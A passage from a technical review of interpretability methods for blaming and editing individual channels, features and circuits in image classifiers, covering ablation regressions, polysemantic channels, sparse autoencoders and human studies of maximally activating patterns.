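With the target $o$ set to 1, the penalty is zero when the channel doesn't change the probability of the class. Suppose the channel contributes 2 of the cat's logit of 6 and nothing to the dog's logit of 4. The probability of "cat" is 88% with the channel and 50% without it, a ratio of 1.76. If the channel added 2 to both logits, the ratio would be 1 and the penalty would be zero. The channel can keep its weights as long as it doesn't favour one class over the others.

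The researchers planted a source of error so that they could test the edit on errors whose source they knew. They trained networks to tell five kinds of animal apart, using training sets in which, for example, every dog appeared with a chair. They then tested the networks on dogs without chairs. For comparison, they tried a simpler penalty that shrinks the suspect channel's own term in the class's logit. They also used a separate diagnostic method to measure how often the planted concept was among the top three reasons for an error.

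| Planted link | Accuracy before | Change, simpler penalty | Change, ratio penalty | Errors with planted concept in top three, before | Change, ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with chair | 49.35% | −2.74 | +12.37 | 81.7% | −78.0 |
| Cat with book | 67.61% | −4.09 | +2.65 | 93.5% | −53.0 |
| Bird with sand | 58.51% | −6.53 | +19.27 | 94.4% | −5.1 |
| Dog with water | 39.22% | +4.65 | +3.22 | 85.0% | −43.3 |
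| Cat with keyboard | 54.53% | +7.66 | +23.29 | 38.3% | −30.3 |

The ratio penalty improved accuracy in all five cases, by 12 points on average, and the simpler penalty beat it only for dogs with water. For birds, though, accuracy rose by 19 points while sand was still among the top three reasons for nearly 90% of the remaining errors. If breaking the link to sand had produced the gain, sand should have dropped much further down the list. Retraining the decision layer may have helped in some other way, and Ju and colleagues don't report results for a network retrained without either penalty.

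The results are more modest on Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A normally trained network averaged 91.73% accuracy, but only 66.04% on the worst combination of bird and background. The researchers looked at pictures for 30 of the 2,048 channels and edited 6 that responded to water or forest, which raised accuracy on the worst combination to 68.38%. Saving the network at the point in retraining where its weakest class did best raised it to 72.43%, so more than half of the total gain depended on when they stopped.

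JTT, which trains a network a second time with more emphasis on its mistakes, reached 71.50% but lowered average accuracy by about 5 points. DISC, which uses an outside collection of concept images, reached 83.64%, with an average of 89.78%. If the aim is only to repair the network, DISC is clearly better. With the channel-based edit, an engineer can say what changed, and average accuracy stays slightly higher.

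On Flowers102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, editing three channels raised accuracy on the worst class from 33.33% to 58.33%, while average accuracy fell from 84.66% to 84.26%. The gain may rest on very few photographs, since the two percentages are consistent with 4 and 7 correct answers out of 12. Two common ways of giving difficult cases more weight in training didn't improve accuracy on that class. On Food101, a dataset of dishes, the edit raised accuracy on the worst class from 43.2% to 58.0% but lowered the average. Weighting the classes reached 53.6% on the worst class without any inspection of channels, and slightly improved the average.

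### Predicting what the network does without a set of filters

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, put ablation at the start of the process. Their method, COAR, learns from thousands of ablations how the network would respond to others. For one image, they measure the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class:

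$$f = S_y - \max_{j \neq y} S_j$$

A negative margin means an error. The researchers ablate a random set of filters, record the margin, and repeat this many times. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the filters left in place. If $C'$ is the set of ablated filters, the prediction is:

$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

Each coefficient $w_i$ estimates how much filter $i$ adds to the margin. Suppose an image has a predicted margin of −2, and three filters have coefficients of −0.7, −0.8 and −0.9. The regression predicts that removing all three filters would raise the margin to 0.4, enough to correct the error. Unlike saliency, the coefficients have a sign, so an engineer can tell which filters help the wrong class and which support the right class.

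For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the researchers treated 22,720 filters as components and ran 100,000 ablations, each on a random 5% of the filters (1,136). On new random sets of the same size, COAR's predicted margins had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. The best rival method, which ablates filters one at a time and adds up the effects, reached 0.34. Based on the squared correlations, COAR accounts for about 42% of the variation in the actual margins and the rival method for about 12%.

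Cheng and colleagues compared their estimates of channel contributions with single-channel ablations, treating the effect of each ablation as the channel's true contribution, and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, single ablations poorly predicted what happens when many filters are missing. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks and the kind of ablation differ. Still, a method can predict the effects of single ablations almost perfectly and be of little use for predicting how channels act together.

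Whether COAR or single-channel ablation is the better tool depends on the question. A COAR coefficient describes a filter's average effect in networks with a twentieth of their other filters removed. Ablating channel 328 directly tests whether it changed the intact network's output from "dog" to "cat". COAR is more useful when an engineer suspects that several channels were responsible and wants to find a combination to remove.

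### Correcting one error at a time

Shah and colleagues used the coefficients to correct individual errors. They compared each filter's coefficient for the misclassified image, $w_i^{(z)}$, with its coefficients for a reference set of 50 random images. For a single misclassified image, their score reduces to:

$$\tau_i = \frac{w_i^{(z)} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i / \sqrt{50}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coefficient over the reference images. Levin and colleagues standardise saliency the same way, apart from the constant, also to find filters that are unusually important for a given image. The researchers then ablated the filters with the lowest scores.

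In their main example, ResNet-50 labelled a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and removing three filters corrected the label. They report that they could correct every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set this way, using a separate edit for each image, with a median drop in overall accuracy of at most 0.2%.

COAR corrects every error and Levin and colleagues correct 12%, but much of the difference comes from how they search for filters. COAR's coefficients have a sign and come from ablations, whereas saliency has no sign and comes from tiny changes to the weights. The COAR result also allows a separate edit for each image, while Levin and colleagues report the share corrected by changing a fixed number of filters. With 22,720 filters to choose from, a method that predicts the effects of ablation reasonably well should nearly always find some set that flips the answer.

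Even a 0.2% loss of accuracy on the 50,000 validation photographs means a net 100 new errors to correct one. In the pen example, the images whose margins changed most, for better or worse, shared visual features with the pen, so the filters had evidently been helping to classify some of them.

A more serious problem with blaming the removed filters is that the method works just as well in reverse. Shah and colleagues ablated the filters with the highest scores and made the network misclassify images it had classified correctly, again with only a few filters and without changing overall performance. Those filters were part of the evidence for the right answer, and without them another class scored higher. Few people would say they had been hiding a fault in the network. By the same reasoning, a filter whose removal corrects an error was part of the evidence for the wrong answer, and it may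 have been responding exactly as it should. Ablation can show that the error depended on a filter, but calling the filter faulty also requires an argument about how it should have responded.

The argument is easiest to make when researchers have planted the fault themselves. Shah and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, after adding a blue square to half of the airplane images. Adding the square to test images then cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using COAR and ten pairs of images with and without the square, they found 25 filters, about 1% of the total, to remove. Removing them restored accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on clean images by no more than a point. The researchers seem to have found the filters through which the square caused the errors, though it helped that they knew about the square in advance.

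They also tested COAR on Waterbirds. Removing 210 filters raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 64% to 83%, without lowering average accuracy. This matches DISC's result and is far above what Ju and colleagues achieved by editing six channels of the last layer. The comparison isn't quite fair, since COAR used 20 training images from each combination and so needed to know their backgrounds. Even so, the difference suggests that the network's reliance on backgrounds was spread over many filters, most of them outside the last layer.

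### How the change is made

Setting a channel to zero shifts the activations in later layers away from what those layers were trained on, as Shah and colleagues point out. Part of the effect may come from this shift and not from the loss of the channel's information. Their coefficients remained predictive when they scaled activations down slightly instead, but other methods are less robust. In language models, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares zero ablation with replacing a component's activation by the one it has on a different input. Gradient-based methods that did well under replacement did much worse under zero ablation. The choice of ablation matters here because Cheng and colleagues set channels to their average, while Levin and Shah set filters to zero.

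Ablation can exaggerate a component's importance by disrupting other routes for the same information. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) studied a model that labels positions in a sequence and removed the blocks that give it long-range context. On simulated genetic data, removing them from the trained network lowered accuracy by 0.351. A network trained without them was only 0.042 less accurate, because its normalisation layers supplied most of the context. The larger figure is the right one for explaining what this trained network does, but it doesn't show that only the removed blocks could have supplied the information.

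Removing a channel can also understate its importance. Some networks contain backup components that take over when a primary one is removed, so the output may stay the same even if the primary component normally helps produce it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for such backups in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665 at telling backups from other components, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model before and after removal of the primary components raised the score to 0.941. It is an open question whether image classifiers have backups this clear-cut, but it would be unwise to rule out a channel because removing it alone changed nothing.

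Researchers who repair classifiers by editing weights have usually edited the last convolutional layer, reasoning that its channels respond to the most recognisable things. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) finds that the same kind of repair gives very different results in different layers, and proposes using gradients to find the layer where an edit would most reduce the error. A failed repair in one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network's channels weren't at fault.

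Some recent methods edit features that are easier to name than channels. A *concept bottleneck* model first scores a list of verbal concepts, then uses those scores to choose a class. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) corrected one classifier's confusion of two aircraft, a Model B200 and a DC-3, by deleting a concept for landing gear. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested interventions on the whole ImageNet test set. For each image, it raised the activations of the concepts labeled as present. This corrected 41.08% of the errors but made 2.67% of the correct predictions wrong, and accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%.

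Adding evidence corrected more than three times the share of errors that Levin and colleagues corrected by deleting filters. This supports the suspicion that many errors arise because the network responds too weakly to something it should detect. But the intervention used labels that gave the network new information about each photograph, so the result doesn't show how many errors an engineer could correct without them.

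In one error, the network classified a picture as "barbershop" because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" was strongly active, although the picture contained no such sign. The researchers' proposed edit sets that activation to zero. It is reasonable to call the activation itself a mistake, because the concept is defined in words that anyone can check against the picture. Channel 330 has only its top patches to define it, so it is harder to say whether it was wrong to respond to a dog's ear.

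## The view that a single channel is the wrong unit to blame

Channel 330 is named for its top patches, which show cats' ears. Blaming it for the dog error assumes that it responds to one kind of thing and that the evidence for a cat's ear is mainly in that channel. Either assumption can be wrong. A channel may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated things, and many channels may carry the same feature.

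*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why channels become polysemantic. Features don't have to line up with individual channels, because the next layer takes weighted sums and can read a feature from a combination of channels as easily as from one. A network can also learn more features than it has channels, which researchers call superposition.

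A layer with four channels, A to D, can represent six features if each feature raises a different pair of channels by 1. Suppose a cat's ear raises A and B, and a wheel raises C and D. A filter in the next layer can detect the ear by adding A and B, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU, which gives 1 for the ear and 0 for any of the other five features. This method can fail when features appear together. An ear and a wheel together raise all four channels by 1, but so do the feature for A and C and the feature for B and D. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely appear in the same picture, such as a beak and a car mirror, an example from Hesse and colleagues.

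Suppose this network mistakes a dog for a cat because the dog's ear raised A and B. A trace shows that both channels contributed equally. The patches that activate A most show three kinds of thing, and a researcher who looks at only a few patches could easily name the channel after the wrong one. Setting either A or B to zero disables the ear detector, but it also disables the detectors for two other features. Although the ablation gives a clear result, "channel A caused the error" is a poor description of what happened.

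### A channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers

Hesse and colleagues looked for polysemantic channels in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They first listed the channels that matter to at least two classes. A channel matters to a class if its share of the class's logit exceeds a set threshold on a large enough fraction of that class's training images. Mattering to several classes does not show that a channel is polysemantic, because a channel for fur can support many breeds of dog while having only one meaning.

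The next step checks whether the two classes excite the channel by the same route. The researchers decompose the channel's activation into contributions from the layer below, again using gradient times activation, and average the results over each class's training images. This gives a list $r_t$ for each class $t$, with one number per channel of the lower layer. They compare the lists for two classes by cosine similarity:

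$$\cos(r_1, r_2) = \frac{r_1 \cdot r_2}{\|r_1\|\,\|r_2\|}$$

The similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no channels in common. If clocks give the list (3, 1, 0) and cauliflowers give (0, 1, 3), the similarity is 1/10. The researchers count a channel as polysemantic when the similarity is below 0.5.

Channel 1660 matters to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47. That is only just under the threshold, and a cut-off of 0.45 would not have flagged the channel. The images are stronger evidence that it responds to both classes. The patches that activate it most strongly come from both, and an image synthesised to excite it contains cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks.

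To separate the two meanings, the researchers insert an extra layer in which three new channels replace the original. Suppose the original computes $2a + 3b + s$, where $a$ comes from a lower channel that matters for clocks, $b$ from one that matters for cauliflowers, and $s$ from one that both classes use. The first new channel drops the cauliflower input, the second drops the clock input, and the third keeps only the shared one. The network adds the first two and subtracts the third:

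$$(2a + s) + (3b + s) - s = 2a + 3b + s$$

The sum restores the original channel, so the split doesn't change the network's predictions. Across all the polysemantic channels in that layer, the two new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original's activation on images of their own class. On images of the other class, they averaged between −9% and −21%. The third channel stayed close to zero, so it rarely needs a separate explanation.

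The method separates only two meanings at a time, and someone has to choose the thresholds. Because it depends on class labels, it probably works best in late layers. Faint cauliflower patterns still appear in the image synthesised for the clock channel, perhaps because the new channels share some inputs. The researchers measured the separation on images from the two classes, so it is unclear how well the method works on a misclassified photograph that belongs to neither.

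Comparing input lists could help explain an error even without the split. Cheng and colleagues' tree already decomposes channel 330 into the channels of conv3_3 for the dog's ear. A researcher could run the same decomposition for the cats' ears among the channel's top patches and compare the two lists. If the lists were similar, that would support the name "cat's ear" for this photograph. If they were different, that would suggest that the dog's ear had excited the channel in some other way, though pose or lighting might also account for the difference.

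### The same evidence in many channels

The picket fence misclassified as a church shows how an error can spread across several channels. Cheng and colleagues compared peak activations and found that the four leading "picket fence" channels fell by 11.3, 14.5, 4.7 and 11.1, while the four leading "church" channels rose by 8.7, 10.4, 16.4 and 5.5. Channel 188 rose the most, but blaming it alone would leave out most of the measured change.

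In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) makes the much broader claim that each deep channel retains content from the whole scene. Shu uses gradients to carry one channel's activations on a photograph back to the pixels. Small corrections, trained to reproduce the photograph, rescale the signal along the way. The resulting picture, called an inversion, shows the animal and its surroundings for channel after channel.

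Shu measured the overlap by calculating the share of the inversions' energy that a single common picture accounts for. This share was 77.4% for bird photographs in a ConvNeXt-Base network and 95.9% for pet photographs in a ResNet-50. The strongest control, which used scrambled or random signals, reached 15.2% and 19.7%. When Shu subtracted the average inversion from every channel's inversion, the shares dropped to 13.4% and 24.1%, against 14.7% and 20.1% for the strongest control. The common picture therefore accounted for almost all of the difference between the inversions and noise on this measure.

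This is weak evidence for superposition in the usual sense, because a shared picture of the scene isn't a set of unrelated features packed into one channel. The picture may also come partly from the method. The gradients depend on which parts of the network were active on this photograph, so tracing back to the pixels can introduce the scene's outline whichever channel the researcher starts from. Shu's controls give some reason for caution, because the inversions resembled the scene only after training that rewards the resemblance. Their structural similarity to the photograph was 0.014 with untrained corrections and 0.378 after training. Their energy was spread broadly over the image in both cases, scoring 0.869 before training and 0.894 after, on a scale where 1 means a perfectly even spread.

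Shu's experiments on the channels themselves are more useful here. A new linear classifier trained on only a tenth of ConvNeXt-Base's final channels reached 87.50% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny pictures in 100 classes, compared with 88.23% using all the channels. With 2% of the channels, or about 20 chosen at random, accuracy was still 80.72%. Information about the class is clearly available in many channels. However, the experiment replaced the original decision layer, which might still rely on only a few of them.

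When Shu combined the inversions of channels with positive weights for a class, 42.5% of the energy fell on the bird in the photograph. The figure was the same for channels with negative weights. Birds cover roughly 40% to 55% of these images, so neither group singled out the bird. When both groups were combined, 72.2% of the energy fell on it. If that reflects how the network works, part of the evidence for a class lies in the difference between channels that respond to much the same scene, and listing only the top positive contributors would miss it. The effect didn't appear in the one vision transformer that Shu tested.

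### Learning which channels contribute together

Melander and colleagues learn groups of channels from the network's behaviour instead of choosing them by hand. Their method, CODEC, looks for sets of channels whose contributions tend to rise and fall together across many images.

They start with the highest logit for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. For a misclassified photograph, this is the wrong class's logit, so the data include the contributions behind errors. They then calculate each channel's contribution with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over 10 steps as the activations grow from a baseline to their actual values. The average accounts for changes in the gradient better than a single gradient does, and the contributions add up to the logit's change from the baseline, apart from the error of using so few steps. Finally, they add up the positions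 within each channel to get one number per channel per photograph.

The last step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a short list of ingredients. An encoder turns the channel contributions $c$ into a list of loadings $z$, most of which are zero. A decoder multiplies the loadings by a learned dictionary $D$:

$$\hat{c} = Dz \qquad \text{with } D \text{ and the encoder chosen to minimise } \|c - \hat{c}\|^2$$

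Each column of $D$ is a mode, a fixed pattern of weights over the channels. Suppose one mode is (2, 1, 0), another is (0, 1, 3), and a photograph has channel contributions of (2.1, 1.0, 0.1). A loading of 1 on the first mode and 0 on the second gives (2, 1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.02. The photograph can then be described by one active mode instead of the two or three channels that a trace would list.

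For ResNet-50, the researchers used three times as many modes as channels and set every loading below 0.9 to zero. The modes reproduced an average of 85% of the variation in the contributions across layers. The training used no class labels, but the modes matched individual classes better than single channels did. They also matched classes better than modes learned from activations did, particularly in the middle of the network.

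To test whether the modes matter, the researchers found the mode most correlated with each class and removed the channels it weights most heavily. They also tried keeping those channels and removing the rest of the layer. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels (about 20 in a layer of 1,024), chosen with the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Over all 1,000 classes, the contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than the activation modes.

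These are good tests of whether a group of channels supports a class. But they measure accuracy over many photographs, and a mode that is necessary for recognizing cats in general may have little to do with why the network called one dog a cat. The published modes also use only positive contributions, so if the network made the error because some channels lowered the score for "dog", CODEC as the researchers ran it would not show those channels. And although the modes are learned combinations, the researchers tested them by removing whole channels, which also removed everything else those channels represent.

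### Sparse features and circuits in vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut a photograph into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and pass information between patches through an operation called attention. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, often uses one. Individual numbers in these lists are often hard to interpret, so researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder on the lists to look for features that are easier to interpret. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for individual patches. The researchers can then retrieve other pictures that activate the same feature to form a hypothesis about what it represents, which they treat as something to test.

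In Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), *From What to How*, the autoencoder describes CLIP's summary of a whole image, $x$, as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for component $i$, $a_i$ is how strongly the image activates it, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Up to 64 of the 30,000 components can be active at once. The researchers estimate a component's contribution to the match between image and text by multiplying its activation by the gradient, as Cheng and colleagues do for channels. They then standardise the contribution against a reference set, as Levin and colleagues do with saliency, and flag the component for inspection if the result is above 3.

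They found hundreds of unexpectedly important components, linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns, text inside pictures, and accidental regularities in the data. Compound nouns show why a better unit doesn't settle what to blame. A component for cabbages might respond correctly to a cabbage and still raise the score for "cabbage butterfly", because the text contains the word "cabbage". The fault would lie in how CLIP represents the text, even though the component would have the right name and one clear meaning. In a separate study of skin lesions, the researchers used the components to find and correct a classifier's reliance on background features, which made the classifier more robust.

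Typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture, cause the clearest errors for testing sparse features. For example, CLIP may label an object "tiger" because that word is written across it. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports state-of-the-art defence against these attacks by changing the activations of sparse features. But the researchers know the cause of these errors in advance, as Shah and colleagues did with the blue square they planted.

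Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, trace connections instead of features. They treat a vision transformer as a graph of attention heads and MLP blocks, the two kinds of component that add information to its running representation of the image. An edge carries one component's output to a later component. The researchers pair each photograph with a copy in which they have painted out the object. They replace the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from the copy, and discard the edge if this has little effect on the target class's logit relative to its rivals. The remaining edges form a circuit. The researchers test it by measuring how accurately the network classifies when only those edges carry the original signal.

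An edge can separate two roles of one component, since the researcher can cut the connection involved in an error and keep the others. The resulting circuits were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. To correct an error, the researchers estimate a direction $v$ that the misleading signal adds to a component's output $h$, and remove some or all of it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p)\,v \qquad p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

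The number $p$ measures how much of $v$ is present, and $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. With $h = (3, 1)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the result is $(0, 1)$. Żukowska and colleagues report that such changes defended CLIP against typographic attacks and corrected confusions between similar classes, which they take as evidence of real mechanisms.

That may be too generous for the confusions, since Shah and colleagues could flip correct answers as easily as wrong ones. The circuits also have a problem with units, because each node is a whole attention head or MLP block, which can hold many features. An edge therefore shows where information went but not what it was. If two edges carry the same evidence, testing them in order can discard the first as unnecessary and keep the second, which would make one of two equally good routes look like the only one.

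### Why researchers still use channels

Channels have the advantage that the network itself computes them, so no one has to train a second model to find them. Setting a channel to zero shows exactly what the network does without it. A sparse autoencoder adds an approximation. CODEC's modes leave about 15% of the variation in contributions unexplained on average, and the share could well be higher for misclassified photographs, which are often unusual. Hesse and colleagues make a similar complaint and add that sparse autoencoders don't explain individual neurons. They also cite research in which the technique produced interpretable features from transformers with random weights.

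The objection about approximation is weaker for interventions, because a researcher can subtract a single component, $a_i v_i$, from the activations and leave everything else in place, including the error term $\varepsilon$. This is as exact as ablating a channel. It is still unclear whether $v_i$ is a feature that the network uses or a convenient summary that the autoencoder found, and the answer depends partly on the autoencoder's settings. Melander and colleagues found nearly the same modes when they changed the random starting point, which is reassuring. However, a dictionary no larger than the number of channels gave less stable modes in later layers, and a larger one added mostly redundant modes.

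Learned features can also get the wrong name. Attention mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a feature is most active may not be what activated it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced features in CLIP back to the patches that activated them, and these were often not the patches with the highest activation. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name.

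Polysemanticity may matter less for a single photograph than critics of blaming single channels suggest. If channel 1660 contributed to an error on a picture with a digital clock and no cauliflower, setting it to zero would remove its response to the clock, and its response to cauliflower would be irrelevant. Its several meanings make it harder to name and riskier to edit permanently, but they don't invalidate the test on that photograph. The spread of one feature over many channels is a more serious problem for blaming channel 330, because other channels could supply the same evidence if it were removed.

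Cheng and colleagues concede this point. They propose analysing channels with overlapping contribution maps as a group but leave that for future work, and they use the overlap only to hide near-duplicates in the tree.

Testing a group of channels, like testing a single one, needs no second model, and the ablation is still exact. For the misclassified dog, a researcher would collect the conv4_3 channels whose maps overlap on the ear, remove them together, and compare the drop in the cat score with the drop from removing channel 330 alone. Overlap is only a rough guide to which channels belong together, because two channels active on the same ear can respond to different features, such as its outline and its fur, or have opposite effects on the cat score. The researcher would have to check the sign of each channel's contribution and compare the channels' inputs before treating them as a single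 piece of evidence.

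## Do maximally activating patterns show what the channel responded to in this image?

Cheng and colleagues named channel 330 after the cats' ears in the patches that activated it most, and their explanation of the dog error depends on that name. Gradients and ablation can show that a channel mattered, but not what it responded to.

### How researchers obtain the patterns

The simplest way to find a channel's maximally activating patterns is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the channel's peak activation on each, and keep the photographs with the highest peaks. Researchers then crop each one to the receptive field of the peak, which is the part of the photograph that can affect the activation at that position.

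Cropping an image to a channel's receptive field narrows down what excited the channel but doesn't isolate it, because receptive fields grow with depth. If neighbouring positions in a layer's input are $s$ pixels apart, a filter 3 positions wide extends the field by $2s$ pixels. Each pooling step in VGG-16 extends it by $s$ and then doubles $s$. The field is therefore 92 by 92 pixels for conv4_3 and 196 by 196 for conv5_3, in a photograph of 224 by 224. A patch for channel 330, in conv4_3, has room for an ear and a good part of the head, and a patch for channel 328, in conv5_3, covers about three quarters of the photograph.

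The other method is to synthesise an image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, credit Erhan and colleagues with introducing it in 2009. The researcher starts from random noise $x_0$ and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the channel's average activation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big(\bar{F}_k(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big)$$

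Here $\eta$ is the size of each step, and $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Without some regularisation, the result tends to look like noise. Many versions, including the widely used one in *Feature Visualization*, also shift or rotate the image a little between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after these changes remain.

A synthesised image should in principle be more precise than a patch. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a channel responds to, whereas a synthesised image could contain only the eye. But the penalty also shapes the image, so a researcher who adjusts the penalty until the images look good may be learning partly about the penalty and not just the channel.

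### From shared patches to a mistaken ear

The explanation of the dog error consists of three claims: the top patches all show a cat's ear, the dog's ear resembles one, and this resemblance activated the channel.

The patches are weak evidence that channel 330 responds to ears, because pictures of cats have much else in common, including fur and whiskers. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) faced the same problem in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* when they asked people to describe what activates the features of an ImageNet classifier. If all the examples came from one class, people would find several common patterns, some of them unrelated to the feature. They therefore showed the three strongest images from each of two classes, such as marimbas and ice lollies, which have much less in common. The equivalent for channel 330 would be to add the strongest patches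 from another animal. If those patches also centred on ears, it would be less likely that the channel was responding to fur or whiskers.

The patches also depend on which photographs the researcher searched. Ju and colleagues examined one channel in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 and could recognise only some of its concepts in the top photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Spiders, for example, appeared in their synthesised pictures but not in those photographs. Similarly, a channel that responds to any pointed ear could look like a cat's-ear channel if most of the pointed ears in the dataset belonged to cats.

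Resemblances are easy to find, and a viewer who knows the network's prediction accepts the ones that fit it and overlooks the others. If the top patches had shown gabled roofs, the same triangular ear would have looked a little like a roof, but nobody would have believed that explanation because the network had answered "cat".

### How well people read the patterns

Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can predict a channel's behaviour from its patterns. For channels of GoogLeNet, they showed ten participants nine images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it weakly, and asked them which of two new photographs would excite it more. Participants were right 82% of the time when the example images were synthesised and 92% of the time when they were photographs. Guessing would give 50%.

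The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people again did better with photographs than with synthesised images, scoring 91% against 72%, and those who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Scores were lower when participants saw only one strongly exciting image: 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthesised one. A published figure that shows one picture per channel therefore gives readers much less evidence than the researcher had.

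These results favour the dataset patches that Cheng and colleagues use. But the two photographs in each trial came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which made the choice about as easy as possible. Diagnosing an error also requires knowing which part of a photograph the channel responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, studied a question closer to that problem. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more.

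With no example images, participants were right 60% of the time, perhaps because people can often guess that the main object matters more than the background. Synthesised images raised this to only 68%, and other kinds of examples, including photographs, to 66% or 67%. These low scores matter less in an error trace, where the contribution map already supplies the location. But they suggest that people who have studied a channel's top patches know less about what activates it than they probably think.

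*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest study. It repeated the two-photograph task for 767 channels and other units in nine networks, collecting over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people. With photographs as examples, participants scored around 80% for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets made no practical difference, and scores were slightly lower for the newest architectures than for GoogLeNet.

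They report that interpretability "breaks down dramatically" when the photographs to be judged excite the unit less strongly, which makes the task harder. This is their most important result for error traces, because top patches are by definition the strongest in the dataset, and a misclassified photograph may well excite the unit less strongly than they do.

### What the maximum leaves open

Borowski and colleagues mention a related worry, that a picture of the maximum can miss features that reach only, say, 70% of it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turn this worry into a theorem. Suppose a researcher knows the inputs that excite a unit most and least, and the two activations. The researcher can always guess the midpoint for any new image, and the error will be at most half the range:

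$$|f(x) - \text{guess}| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

No rule based on this information can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For any rule and any unit it seems to work on, another unit exists with the same two extremes on which the rule is off by at least half the range. No such rule can guarantee to tell whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

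Suppose two channels both have their maximum activation, 10, on the same cat's ear. The first has an activation of 8 on dogs' ears and 1 on roofs, and the second has these two values reversed. Their maximally activating pattern is the same, but only the first channel would help explain the misclassification as a dog.

The theorem is about the worst case. Trained channels are far from arbitrary, and researchers usually look at several patches, so the patterns can still be useful. The participants who scored 92% clearly learned something from them. But a claim about how a channel behaves below its maximum needs evidence from inputs that activate it less strongly.

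That evidence takes little extra work to collect, because the search for top patches already records every activation. Suppose the top patches for channel 330 reach 20 and the dog's ear reaches 8. The researcher can draw 100 random patches with activations between 7 and 9. If 90 of them show cats' ears, the name "cat's ear" also fits the channel at the dog's activation level. If they show 20 cats' ears, 45 dogs' ears, 15 ears of other animals and 20 objects without ears, "ear" would be a better name, and it would be odd to call the response to the dog's ear a mistake. The counts also depend on how many cats and dogs the dataset contains, so the researcher should divide the count for each animal by the number of that animal in the dataset.

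A second check uses only photographs of the true class, here dogs. The researcher ranks the photographs by how strongly they activate the channel and looks at where the activation peaks in each one. If the peaks fall mainly on pointed ears, the explanation of the error becomes more plausible, though the channel may need a broader name. If they fall on collars or patches of grass, the peak on this dog's ear needs another explanation.

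Top patches have a further gap, which is that they show what excites a channel and not what holds it back. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, ask how a network could build a banana channel that ignores ducks' bills, which have a similar shape and colour. One way is to give the channel negative weights from earlier channels that respond to ducks. To study this, the researchers split a channel's activation, before ReLU, into the positive and negative contributions $c_i$ from an earlier layer:

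$$E^+ = \sum_i \max(c_i, 0) \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max(-c_i, 0) \qquad F \approx E^+ - E^-$$

An activation of 8 could come from 9 of excitation and 1 of inhibition, or from 20 of excitation and 12 of inhibition, and the top patches can't show which. The images that inhibit a channel most don't help much either. In an experiment, people learned to predict the inhibiting images from the exciting ones in the first layer but not in later layers. Hamblin and colleagues instead look for "tense" images, which strongly excite and inhibit a channel at the same time.

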